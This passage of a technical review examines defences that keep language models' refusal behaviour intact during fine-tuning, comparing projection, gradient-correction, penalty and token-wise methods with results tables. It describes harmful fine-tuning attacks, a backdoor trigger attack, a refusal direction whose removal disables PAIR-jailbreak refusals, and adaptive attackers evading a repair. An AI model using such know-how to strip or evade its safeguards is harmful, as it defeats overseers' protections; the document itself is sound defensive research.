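The loss of 0.8 comes only from the overlap between the two inputs. A benign input of (0, 1) would have lost nothing, and one pointing the same way as h would have lost the whole effect. GuardSpace has an advantage here over a projection made after training because P is in place from the start, so gradient descent can enlarge the remaining entry. Raising it from 1 to about 2.33 would restore the full effect of 1.4 on the benign input and still have no effect on the harmful one.

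GuardSpace also starts the adapter matrices B and A from the 128 components of the weight matrix that contribute least to its output on harmful prompts, rather than from zero, and freezes the remaining components. Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtract the starting value of BAP from the frozen weights so that the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 GSM8K training examples, varying how many were harmful. Before fine-tuning, the model had a harmful score of 2.4% on malicious prompts absent from the training data and solved 13.8% of the math problems. AsFT, the strongest competing method in their comparison, penalizes the component of the update orthogonal to Safe LoRA's V during training.

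| Harmful share | Harmful score, LoRA | Harmful score, Safe LoRA | Harmful score, AsFT | Harmful score, GuardSpace | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 2.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
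| 20% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 24.6% | 24.4% |

The accuracies move up and down without a pattern, so I would read nothing into gaps of a few points.

The safety result is much clearer. GuardSpace stayed close to the starting model's safety level at every share of harmful data, while the other methods became less safe as that share rose.

An ablation shows that most of the protection comes from the projector. With 10% harmful data, removing the special starting point raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 5.2%. Removing the projector raised it to 52.0%, nearly as high as with plain LoRA.

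At the same 10% share, GuardSpace reduced the harmful score from 30.0% to 3.2% on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, while accuracy fell from 66.4% to 65.4%. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the harmful score fell from 50.0% to 2.8%, but accuracy with both LoRA (69.8%) and GuardSpace (70.2%) was below the starting model's 77.2%, so there was no task gain to preserve.

Results for SaLoRA, a similar earlier method that also uses a projector built from safety activations, are a reason for some caution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it did worse than every other defence when they tried to reproduce it. In tests by Kim and colleagues on harmless mathematics data, attacks succeeded slightly more often with SaLoRA than with ordinary LoRA on both Llama-3 models (6.6% against 5.8%, and 9.4% against 8.2%).

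### Which prompts the projector has to cover

The guarantee ΔWPX = 0 covers only the activations in X and their linear combinations, so the output can still change for a harmful prompt whose activations point in other directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a harmful prompt missing from X gives the activation (0.6, 0.8). The unprotected update changes the output by 1.4, and the projected update changes it by 0.8. But if training has enlarged the remaining entry to 2.33 to recover performance on the benign task, the projected update changes the output by about 1.9, more than the unprotected one.

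The harmful prompts used to build the projector must therefore cover the kinds the model will later receive. GuardSpace's harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that 200 to 300 prompts are enough. Changing the source of the prompts made little difference. Their default projector uses 520 prompts from a set they call RealToxicityPrompts, although their reference and download link both point to SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse.

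This is good evidence for plainly worded harmful requests, since the test prompts were new to the model. It is weaker evidence for requests that are disguised, in another language or buried in a long document, because these may produce quite different activations. The derivation also leaves two gaps. If X contains only activations from prompt tokens, the exact guarantee extends only to the first token of the answer, because later tokens produce activations that were not in X. The constraint also does not apply to innocent questions, which is where emergent misalignment appears.

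### Freezing in rotated coordinates

The method of Kim and colleagues, which freezes a tenth of the entries of W̃ = WU, is also a kind of null-space projection. The columns uⱼ of U are the directions of the activations on safety examples, like the qᵢ above. Freezing entry (i, j) of W̃ means that row i of the update multiplied by uⱼ must equal zero, so output i cannot change its response to direction uⱼ.

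GuardSpace blocks weight updates along the same input directions for every output of a layer. Kim and colleagues block a direction only for outputs where the safety gradient is large, which leaves more freedom to learn the task. The protected directions still overlap substantially with those the task uses. On held-out data, they carried 53% of the squared activation on safety examples and 36% on mathematics problems. Freezing the same number of ordinary weights gave 32% and 29%.

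The safety gains were largest for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in the previous section. They were smaller for five other models, also fully fine-tuned on harmless mathematics data, mostly because ordinary fine-tuning had done less damage. Attack success is again averaged over plain requests and jailbreaks.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, rotated and frozen | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, rotated and frozen |
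|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Several competing methods had lower attack success on some of these models but learned the task much less well. AsFT, for example, reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 3.4%, but accuracy was only 5.7%. The training data were harmless, so the table gives no evidence about fine-tuning on contaminated data.

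On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 1% of the rotated entries gave 6.8% attack success, about the same as the 6.9% with 10% frozen. Only a very small number of entries may matter, or the rotation itself may help. The optimizer, AdamW, scales each coordinate separately, so it takes a different path in rotated coordinates even with nothing frozen. A run with the rotation but no freezing would distinguish these explanations.

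Preparing the rotation takes about nine and a half minutes, compared with 39 minutes for the training run. In the LoRA version, the constraint no longer holds exactly, because the update is a product of two matrices and freezing entries in each does not fix entries of the product. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that version had a 4.2% attack success rate and 24.0% accuracy, making it slightly less safe than Safe LoRA but slightly better at the task.

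### Correcting each gradient step

All of these methods fix the protected directions once. Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), introduced by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, recomputes them at every training step. It compares the gradient gᵘ from a batch of task examples with the gradient gˢ from a single safety example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines.

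A small step −ηgᵘ against the task gradient changes the safety loss by approximately −η⟨gˢ, gᵘ⟩, where ⟨gˢ, gᵘ⟩ is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. If this sum is negative, the step raises the safety loss and makes the refusal less likely. Each step of SPF therefore runs as follows.

1. Compute gᵘ and gˢ.
2. If ⟨gˢ, gᵘ⟩ ≥ 0, take the ordinary step.
3. Otherwise, arrange both gradients as matrices Gᵘ and Gˢ, one pair for each weight matrix, and find the k strongest output directions of Gˢ by singular value decomposition. Call them U_k.
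4. Take the step with G = Gᵘ − U_k U_kᵀ Gᵘ.

Step 4 removes everything the task gradient would write into k output directions, for every input, whereas subtracting only the component of gᵘ along gˢ would remove a single dimension. With k = 10 and 4,096 rows, step 4 removes only about 0.24% of the space, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that learning slows by a correspondingly small amount.

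They chose a small k because ten directions held 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 45% for the mathematics gradient and 35% for the code gradient. Part of the difference may come from the length of the examples. A layer's gradient on one example is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so a short refusal gives a gradient with few directions whatever its subject.

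Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 95.5%, while fine-tuning with SPF raised it only to 1.9%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 23.6% to 98.5% without SPF and to 24.0% with it. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 12.1% to 98.8% without SPF and to 12.4% with it. SPF thus preserves the starting model's level of safety, which was rather poor for Mistral. After training on GSM8K and the harmful examples together, the Llama model fulfilled 97.4% of harmful requests without SPF and none with it. Its mathematics accuracy was 84.9% without SPF and 84.7% with it, and SPF increased training time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU-hours.

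Lee and colleagues' partly frozen models stopped refusing harmful requests when the fine-tuning data included 100 harmful examples, because the damage moved to layers that were not frozen. SPF may avoid this because it recomputes the safety gradient at every step, which updates the protected directions as the model changes. The training settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

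After harmless mathematics training with SPF, Mistral's attack success rate was 1.8%, down from 23.6% before training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute such improvements to task gradients that happen to agree with the safety gradient, which SPF lets through. However, attack success would also fall if the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests, and neither the mathematics score nor MMLU would reveal this.

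A single general safety example worked about as well as a batch of 64, but an example about one category of harm did not always protect against the others. Raising k to 100 or 1,000 noticeably lowered mathematics accuracy.

Their theory also bounds how far safety can drift. If the curvature of the safety loss is at most β, one step raises that loss by at most

(βη²/2) ‖g‖²,

where g is the corrected gradient. The bound assumes that the step is exactly at right angles to the safety gradient, while SPF removes only the k strongest directions of an estimate from one example. Even under that assumption the allowance is above zero at each step, so it adds up as training continues.

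*SPARD* (2026) corrects the weights instead of the gradient. It takes the full task step, then moves the weights back into a region where a linear approximation of the safety loss stays below a limit. This limit can be the starting model's average loss on a set of safety examples. The correction directly controls the outcome on those examples, whichever directions the task step used.

### Splitting the update by Fisher information

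Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, use projection to divide the update, and then penalize the parts instead of deleting one. Their method is called AlignGuard-LoRA and acts during training. It relies on the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[∇L ∇Lᵀ],

the average product of the loss gradient with itself, which is large in directions where a small change in the weights strongly affects the loss. The steps are:

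1. Decompose F = UΛUᵀ and take the m directions with the largest values in Λ as the columns of U_m.
2. Form the projector P_A = U_m U_mᵀ.
3. Split the LoRA update into ΔW_A = P_A ΔW, which they call alignment-critical, and the task-specific remainder ΔW_T = (I − P_A)ΔW.
4. Add to the task loss the penalties λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖² and λ_T ‖H^½ ΔW_T‖², where H is an optional weighting matrix, and a further term that discourages the two parts from interfering with each other.

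In their small example, F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the penalty for a change (a, b) is 9a² + b². Movement along the sensitive axis is still possible, but its penalty is nine times that of an equal movement along the other axis.

Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix F from the task loss, so the directions with the largest values are those that matter most to the task, and they describe a larger value as a sign of task relevance. They justify calling these directions alignment-critical by reporting that even small updates along them lowered refusal accuracy. That may well be true, but it would mean that the method restrains the update where it would most improve task performance. A Fisher matrix computed on refusals would match the stated aim better.

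In the best reported case, alignment drift was 50% lower than with standard fine-tuning. The researchers measured drift with DriftCheck, their own set of 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them unsafe, after training Llama 3 on standard language benchmarks with no deliberately harmful data mixed in. Average scores on one of these benchmarks, GLUE, stayed within a few points of full fine-tuning. They did not test alignment on any other model family. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the penalty strengths and to m, and that computing the full Fisher matrix takes too much computation for large models. SafeAnchor, a later method for repeated fine-tuning, combines a Fisher-based constraint on gradients with corrective training on safety examples.

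## Whether safety occupies directions of its own

The argument for projection has three premises. The first is that safety behaviour depends on a small set of directions in the weights or activations, called a safety subspace. The second is that a new task needs different directions. The third is that training cannot break the behaviour if it leaves the safety subspace unchanged. If all three held, a trainer could protect safety by removing a small part of every update, with almost no loss in task performance. Good results from a projection method don't establish these premises, because the method may work for another reason, such as making the update smaller.

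The premise that task updates have no component along the safety directions can't be strictly true. If it were, harmless fine-tuning would hardly weaken refusal, and projection would have nothing to remove. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the subspaces of safety and task gradients are often negatively correlated, so learning the task pushes against refusal. Projection only requires the shared component to be small enough that the model can learn the task without it.

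### How many directions refusal depends on

The low-rank deletions by Wei and colleagues and the gradient measurements by Zhang, Ma and colleagues are both good evidence that safety occupies a small number of directions. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what safety training changes and showed that there is more than one.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further to refuse several kinds of jailbreak, which lowered its average harmfulness score on those prompts from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer they then fitted a linear map that turns an activation x from before this training into the corresponding activation from after it,

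x′ ≈ Wx + b.

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. Pan and colleagues took its singular value decomposition, with σᵢ as the strength of the i-th direction, and counted the smallest number k of directions for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ,

where τ is the share of the change to account for. With supervised training, k was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and came back to 1 at the last layer. With preference training it went on rising to the end.

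The largest direction controlled refusal in general, and when Pan and colleagues removed it at layer 25, the model lost its ability to refuse. Smaller directions had narrower roles. One at layer 14 responded to prompts that set an imaginary scene and told the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, a pattern typical of a jailbreak method called PAIR. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts but did not affect how it handled other attacks. A model fine-tuned with an anchor on a single refusal direction could therefore pass a test on plain requests and still lose its protection against one kind of attack. Pan and colleagues' data covered only refusal, and they expect more varied safety data to produce more directions. They did not compare these directions with the ones that tasks use.

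A direction can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient to restore it. Lee and colleagues repeated their activation patching, but restored the clean activations only along the single direction that best summarised the difference. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, this recovered 89% to 100% of the refusals that a full patch recovered. In Llama-3.1-8B it recovered 0% to 39%, depending on the layer and the training run. Adding the clean model's refusal direction back to the activations did no better on Llama, reaching at most 37% refusal. On Qwen one setting reached 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. Refusal evidently depends on more directions in some models than in others.

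### Whether tasks use the same directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the premise about tasks directly. They used the pretrained and safety-trained versions of five models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Like Safe LoRA, they derived the candidate safety subspace from the difference Δ_A between the two versions' weights. They took the k strongest output directions of Δ_A and built two projectors, one that keeps the part of an update lying in those directions and one that removes it. Then they fine-tuned each safety-trained model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset, and applied the projectors to the two updates.

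Two controls replaced the top directions with the same number of others, one drawing them at random from Δ_A's own set and the other taking them from a random matrix. For all three choices, the share of an update's squared size that survived was about the same and rose in step with k, so any difference in behaviour had to come from which directions survived.

A harmful update confined to the top directions of Δ_A did more damage than one confined to random directions, though it should have done less if the top directions were a safe region. The table gives the results for keeping a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is on school mathematics after the mathematics run, and GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 after the harmful run. Each "full update" column shows the change from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, and the random directions are drawn from Δ_A.

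| Model | Accuracy, full update | Accuracy, top quarter | Accuracy, random quarter | Harmfulness, full update | Harmfulness, top quarter | Harmfulness, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
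| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. In their view, any change to the weights along these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

That description fits the two smallest models well. In the other three, the top quarter raised harmfulness clearly more than random directions did, while accuracy differed by only a point either way. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the top quarter accounted for 36% of the rise in harmfulness and the random quarter for 10%. The mathematics gains in these models were small (7 to 11 points), so a real difference in accuracy would be hard to see. Still, the larger models may have some directions that matter more to safety than to mathematics. Such directions would not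 help Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of the update in the alignment subspace, but they might help a method that removes that part.

Ponkshe and colleagues next fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the top k directions of Δ_A from the resulting update. Accuracy and harmfulness both fell as k grew. Deleting these alignment directions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate either way. The hint from Llama-2-7B also disappeared in the contaminated run, where keeping the top quarter of directions and keeping a random quarter both gave a harmfulness score of 1.91. In Qwen2.5-7B some of the gap remained (1.55 against 1.41).

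The result also held when Ponkshe and colleagues projected one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and when they used preference optimization to give Llama-3.2-1B its safety training. In the two Qwen models they checked, MMLU scores stayed stable after projection and needless refusals were between 3% and 6%, so a loss of ability or excessive caution doesn't explain the harmfulness scores.

To isolate safety from everything else in Δ_A, a further experiment used the difference produced by fine-tuning pretrained models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails. But these models learned little safety. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own safety-trained version scored 1.74. Directions from this training are therefore poor candidates for a safety subspace, and their failure to behave like one is only weak evidence that no such subspace exists.

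### Measuring the overlap between subspaces

Even if the top directions of Δ_A are not specific to safety, some other set might be. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with a measure they call mode subspace overlap. For two matrices, take from each the strongest output directions that together hold a chosen share of its squared size, and make them the columns of Q₁ (k₁ columns) and Q₂ (k₂ columns). The overlap is

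MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 when they are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, and the measure means little without this baseline. For instance, two planes that meet at a right angle in three-dimensional space share a line, so their overlap is 1/2. This is less than the 2/3 expected for two random planes.

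Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that safety training and harmful fine-tuning change the same behaviour in opposite directions, so if a safety subspace existed, their updates should overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. The safety and harmful updates did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model.

This is weaker evidence than the projection experiments. The mathematics and harmful runs shared the same starting weights and training recipe, whereas Δ_A comes from a much longer process that began from the pretrained model. So the two short runs would probably resemble each other more than either resembles Δ_A, even if a safety subspace existed. The measure also counts every included direction equally, so five shared safety directions among several hundred would barely change it.

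### What this means for null-space projection

The weight experiments are directly relevant to Safe LoRA and other methods that derive a subspace from the difference between two sets of weights. They are much less relevant to GuardSpace, which builds its projector from activations on harmful prompts. GuardSpace's guarantee follows from algebra, so it holds for the recorded activations even if they closely resemble activations on harmless prompts. The overlap between the two kinds of activations determines how much the guarantee reduces task learning.

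In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tested more directly whether safety has directions of its own. They ran 5,000 competition mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models, recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and measured how much the activation directions overlapped between datasets. The mathematics problems and harmful prompts shared more directions than chance would predict, and in some models they overlapped more than the two harmful sets did with each other. The result was the same when harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals replaced the mathematics problems.

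A projector built from harmful activations will therefore also block directions that tasks use, as Kim and colleagues found with theirs. The loss in task performance can still be small, as it was for GuardSpace, because a task needs only enough free directions to learn from, not all the ones it would otherwise use. GuardSpace's tests used modest amounts of training on one kind of task, so the loss might be greater for a task that needs larger changes to the model.

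Ponkshe and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models. Their overlap measure uses the directions with the most activation, and all prompts share much of that activation, whatever they ask for. The measure can therefore miss a small but consistent difference like the one Lee and colleagues detected with linear probes. Ponkshe and colleagues' narrower claim is easier to defend. They accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, and deny only that these form a stable subspace that affects safety alone and survives further training.

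### Projection compared with plain shrinking

Safe LoRA lowered attack success in several studies, which is puzzling if its subspace has nothing to do with safety. One possible explanation is that the projection shrinks the update, and Lee and colleagues tested this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples and applied a projection like Safe LoRA's to the update in every layer. One control scaled each layer's update to the size of the projected one without changing its direction. Another projected the update onto a random subspace of the same dimension. The clean model refused at least 92% of the test prompts.

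| Training run | Refusal after projection | Refusal after equal shrinking | Refusal after random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all seven weight matrices per layer, 5 passes | 88–96% | 48–78% | 2–36% |
| Ordinary, four attention matrices per layer, 3 passes | 80–94% | 28–70% | 2–22% |
| Adaptive, change spread over many directions | 94–98% | 94–98% | 44–78% |
| Adaptive, largest directions removed during training | 92–94% | 92–94% | 94–96% |

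After ordinary harmful training, projection worked clearly better than shrinking the update, so its effect does not come only from making the update smaller, though a good part of it does. The projection left only 8% to 17% of the update's size, and a gentler setting that left up to 79% restored almost no refusals after ordinary training. Because the training data were entirely harmful, the test cannot measure how much of what a model learned from a useful task would remain after such a large reduction.

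The comparison also doesn't show that the alignment directions caused the better results. The random projection left 42% to 46% of the update, several times more than the alignment projection did, so its poor results may be due to the size of the remaining update as much as its direction. Scaling the random projection down to the same size would separate the two effects. The difference in size might also explain why Ponkshe and colleagues, who did match the sizes, found the alignment directions worse than random ones.

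Projection and shrinking worked equally well against the adaptive attackers. Both brought refusal close to the clean model's level, so neither could do much better than the other. These attackers had also prepared for a different defence, and their updates were smaller than those of the ordinary runs and so easier to shrink away. The choice of direction added nothing in these cases, but Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who had trained against the projection itself.

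### Whether protecting the directions is enough

The remaining premise is that training cannot break refusal by some other route. The evidence on freezing already casts doubt on this, since the damage moved to layers that could still change. Pan and colleagues also found that suppressing most of the smaller directions reduced refusal even when the largest one was left untouched, because the smaller directions in earlier layers feed into the largest one in later layers. And an update that starts at right angles to the protected directions may not stay that way, because the loss surface curves.

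Lee and colleagues approached the same question from the side of the damage. If harmful training breaks refusal along only a few directions, a defender could find these in the update itself and delete them afterwards, without any safety data or any theory about where safety resides. They decomposed each layer's update ΔW and removed its two largest singular directions:

ΔW′ = ΔW − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ.

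This worked well at first. They trained four models for three passes through the data, with 5 to 100 harmful examples, and changed only the attention matrices. Wherever training had broken refusal, the repair restored the refusal rate to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%, although this control removed less of the update. The repaired models refused no more harmless requests than the originals.

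Ordinary changes to the training recipe, not intended to defeat the repair, made it much less effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the clean model's refusal rate under the original recipe. It recovered 74% when training changed all seven weight matrices in each layer, and 35% when that training also ran for eight passes instead of three.

The reason may be that the update grew to more than three times its earlier size between one pass and eight. It did not become more spread out, since its two largest directions held about half of its squared size after one pass and 60% after eight. By a rough calculation from these averages, the part left after the deletion at eight passes was larger than the whole update after two.

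It is also unclear how much the repair harms performance on the task. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful, and removing the four largest directions restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine runs. They also looked for the fewest directions they could remove in each run and still restore refusal, which ranged from one to four. With only those removed, the model kept 98% of its improvement at predicting reference answers, but only 28% of its improvement at writing answers close to them. Some of what the model had learned about the task evidently lay in the same few directions as the damage to refusal.

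An attacker who knew about the repair eliminated its effect by spreading the change evenly over many directions. That attack was easy to detect, because no harmless fine-tune had such an even update. Lee and colleagues calibrated a detector on 75 harmless fine-tunes and ran it on 14 cases in which the repair had failed. It flagged three, all from the spreading attack, but missed all ten ordinary fine-tunes.

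## Penalizing drift from the starting model

Freezing and projection rule out certain changes to the weights. A penalty rules out nothing. The trainer adds a second term to the loss, one that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, and gradient descent looks for weights that do tolerably well on both terms at once:

L_total = L_task + λ · D(starting model, tuned model).

D measures the drift, and λ sets how strongly to penalize it. Methods differ in what they measure (output probabilities, activations or weights) and in the prompts on which they measure it. A penalty on the outputs avoids the trouble that localization and subspace methods ran into, because it doesn't require knowing where in the network refusal is located. But it penalizes all drift, including the drift that the task requires.

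### One token under a KL penalty

The usual measure for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p(v) be the probability that the starting model gives to a possible next token v, and q(v) the probability that the tuned model gives it. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ).

The sum is zero when the two models give the same probabilities at every token and positive otherwise. It becomes very large when the tuned model gives almost no probability to text the starting model would probably have written, such as the opening of a refusal.

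Suppose that the next token can do only two things, comply with a harmful request or refuse it. The starting model complies with probability 0.05, and the fine-tuning data always comply. If the tuned model complies with probability q, its cross-entropy loss is −log q, and the trainer minimizes

−log q + λ [ 0.05 log(0.05/q) + 0.95 log(0.95/(1 − q)) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

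q = (1 + 0.05λ) / (1 + λ).

This is a weighted average of the compliance rates of the data (1, with weight 1) and the starting model (0.05, with weight λ). With no penalty, q goes to 1. It settles at 0.91 when λ = 0.1, at 0.53 when λ = 1, and at 0.14 when λ = 10, which is still almost three times the starting value.

The same arithmetic applies if the unlikely token is the right answer to a mathematics problem. With λ = 10, the model would then learn to give the right answer only 14% of the time. A uniform penalty applies equally to wanted and unwanted changes, so any setting that protects refusal well also slows learning wherever the task requires outputs that are unlikely under the starting model.

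KL divergence is not symmetric, and some methods use KL(q‖p) instead. In the same example, that version gives 0.999, 0.40 and 0.11 for the three values of λ. It barely limits drift when λ is small, because the penalty for never refusing is finite (log 20, about 3), whereas in the other direction it is infinite. Values of λ from different papers are therefore not comparable.

A penalty acts only on the prompts where the trainer computes it. If those are the task examples, neither the penalty nor the task loss covers harmful requests, so refusal survives only to the extent that limiting drift on the task also limits it on those requests. The trainer can instead compute the penalty on a separate set of harmful prompts. This protects refusal directly without penalizing changes on the task examples, but the protection depends on how well the chosen prompts represent other harmful requests. Both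 approaches need the starting model's probabilities, which a frozen copy can compute during training. Goel and colleagues instead compute them once in advance and look them up, which saves computation but takes more memory as the dataset grows.

### Guarding the first few tokens

Safety training changes the opening of an answer far more than the rest of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their pretrained versions at each token of a set of harmful answers, and found it much larger over the first few tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. The opening matters because models tend to continue an answer in the way it began. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests,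 but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Harmful fine-tuning undoes the same few tokens first. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the start of the answers, and six updates were enough to raise attack success from 1.5% to 87.9%. They therefore designed a training objective that resists change mostly at the start of the answer. Let pₜ and qₜ be the probabilities that the starting model and the tuned model give to the t-th token of a training answer. The loss for that answer is

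Σₜ (2/βₜ) log( 1 + (pₜ/qₜ)^βₜ ),

where βₜ sets how strongly position t is guarded. The gradient is easier to interpret than the loss. It equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient at each token, multiplied by

wₜ = 2 / ( 1 + (qₜ/pₜ)^βₜ ).

At the start of training qₜ = pₜ, so every weight is 1 and the model learns as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the starting model, its weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once the tuned model has made a token ten times as likely, these settings give weights of 0.48, 0.02 and 0.89 respectively. The model then learns almost nothing more from tokens two to five, but still learns at nearly full speed from the later tokens, where most of the task's content usually lies.

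The weight never reaches zero, though, and it never changes sign. A KL penalty pulls a probability back once it has moved too far, but the token-wise objective only slows the movement, so with enough training on harmful answers the model would still learn to give them.

In the original tests, this slowing greatly reduced attack success. After training on the 100 harmful examples, attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the token-wise one. On Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT it was 81.6% and 1.9%. In a backdoor attack, where the training data teach the model to comply only when a secret phrase appears, the token-wise loss cut success with the phrase present from 90.9% to 10.9% on the Llama model. It also helped when the training data were harmless. Training the Llama model to summarize dialogues raised attack success to 23.4% with the ordinary loss but only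 to 3.2% with the token-wise one, while the summary score was slightly lower, at 50.1 instead of 51.7. On school mathematics, the token-wise loss reduced the Llama model's accuracy more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, but did not reduce Gemma's.

This is one of the few anchors in this family that other groups have tested, always as a baseline for their own methods. Goel and colleagues included it in their harmful fine-tuning runs. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) also include it, and both mix 10% harmful examples into ordinary task data. The attack success column for *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* uses HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while *Safety Anchor* reports the harmful score.

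| Tested by | Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, token-wise | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, token-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 300 harmful examples | 96.9% | 4.3% | – | – |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 300 harmful examples | 96.9% | 13.7% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics, 10% harmful | 87.0% | 78.5% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
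| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics, 10% harmful | 94.5% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 56.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | News topics, 10% harmful | 95.0% | 45.5% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of four tasks, 10% harmful | 70.7% | 25.1% | 78.1% | 76.0% |

The results do not agree well, and the settings differ in too many ways to say why. The choice of test prompts alone can make a large difference. For the Qwen model trained on mathematics, attack success under the token-wise objective was 80.0% on HarmBench but 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. That model's accuracy was 56.0%, about the same as before training (56.6%), so the objective prevented almost all learning of the task in that run. On school mathematics, however, Lu and colleagues found that training with the token-wise objective gave a higher score than ordinary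 training (88.0% against 82.8%). They found small losses on sentiment and news classification, which they attribute to answers so short that the whole answer falls in the guarded window.

### Penalizing only the tokens that carry refusal

Wang and colleagues instead apply the penalty only to selected words of the vocabulary, because a uniform KL penalty can fail in two ways on contaminated data. If λ is too small, the words that make up a refusal lose their probability and the model loses its safety behaviour. If λ is too large, the penalty keeps every token's probability close to its starting value and the model cannot learn the task. The one-token example shows the same dilemma.

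The PACT method first looks for "safety tokens". The researchers run a safety-trained model and its pretrained version on harmful prompts. At each token of the safe answers, they measure how much more probability the safety-trained model gives to every token in the vocabulary. They average these differences and keep the 50 tokens with the largest averages. In Qwen2.5-7B the top ten include "I", "cannot", "Such", "provide", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

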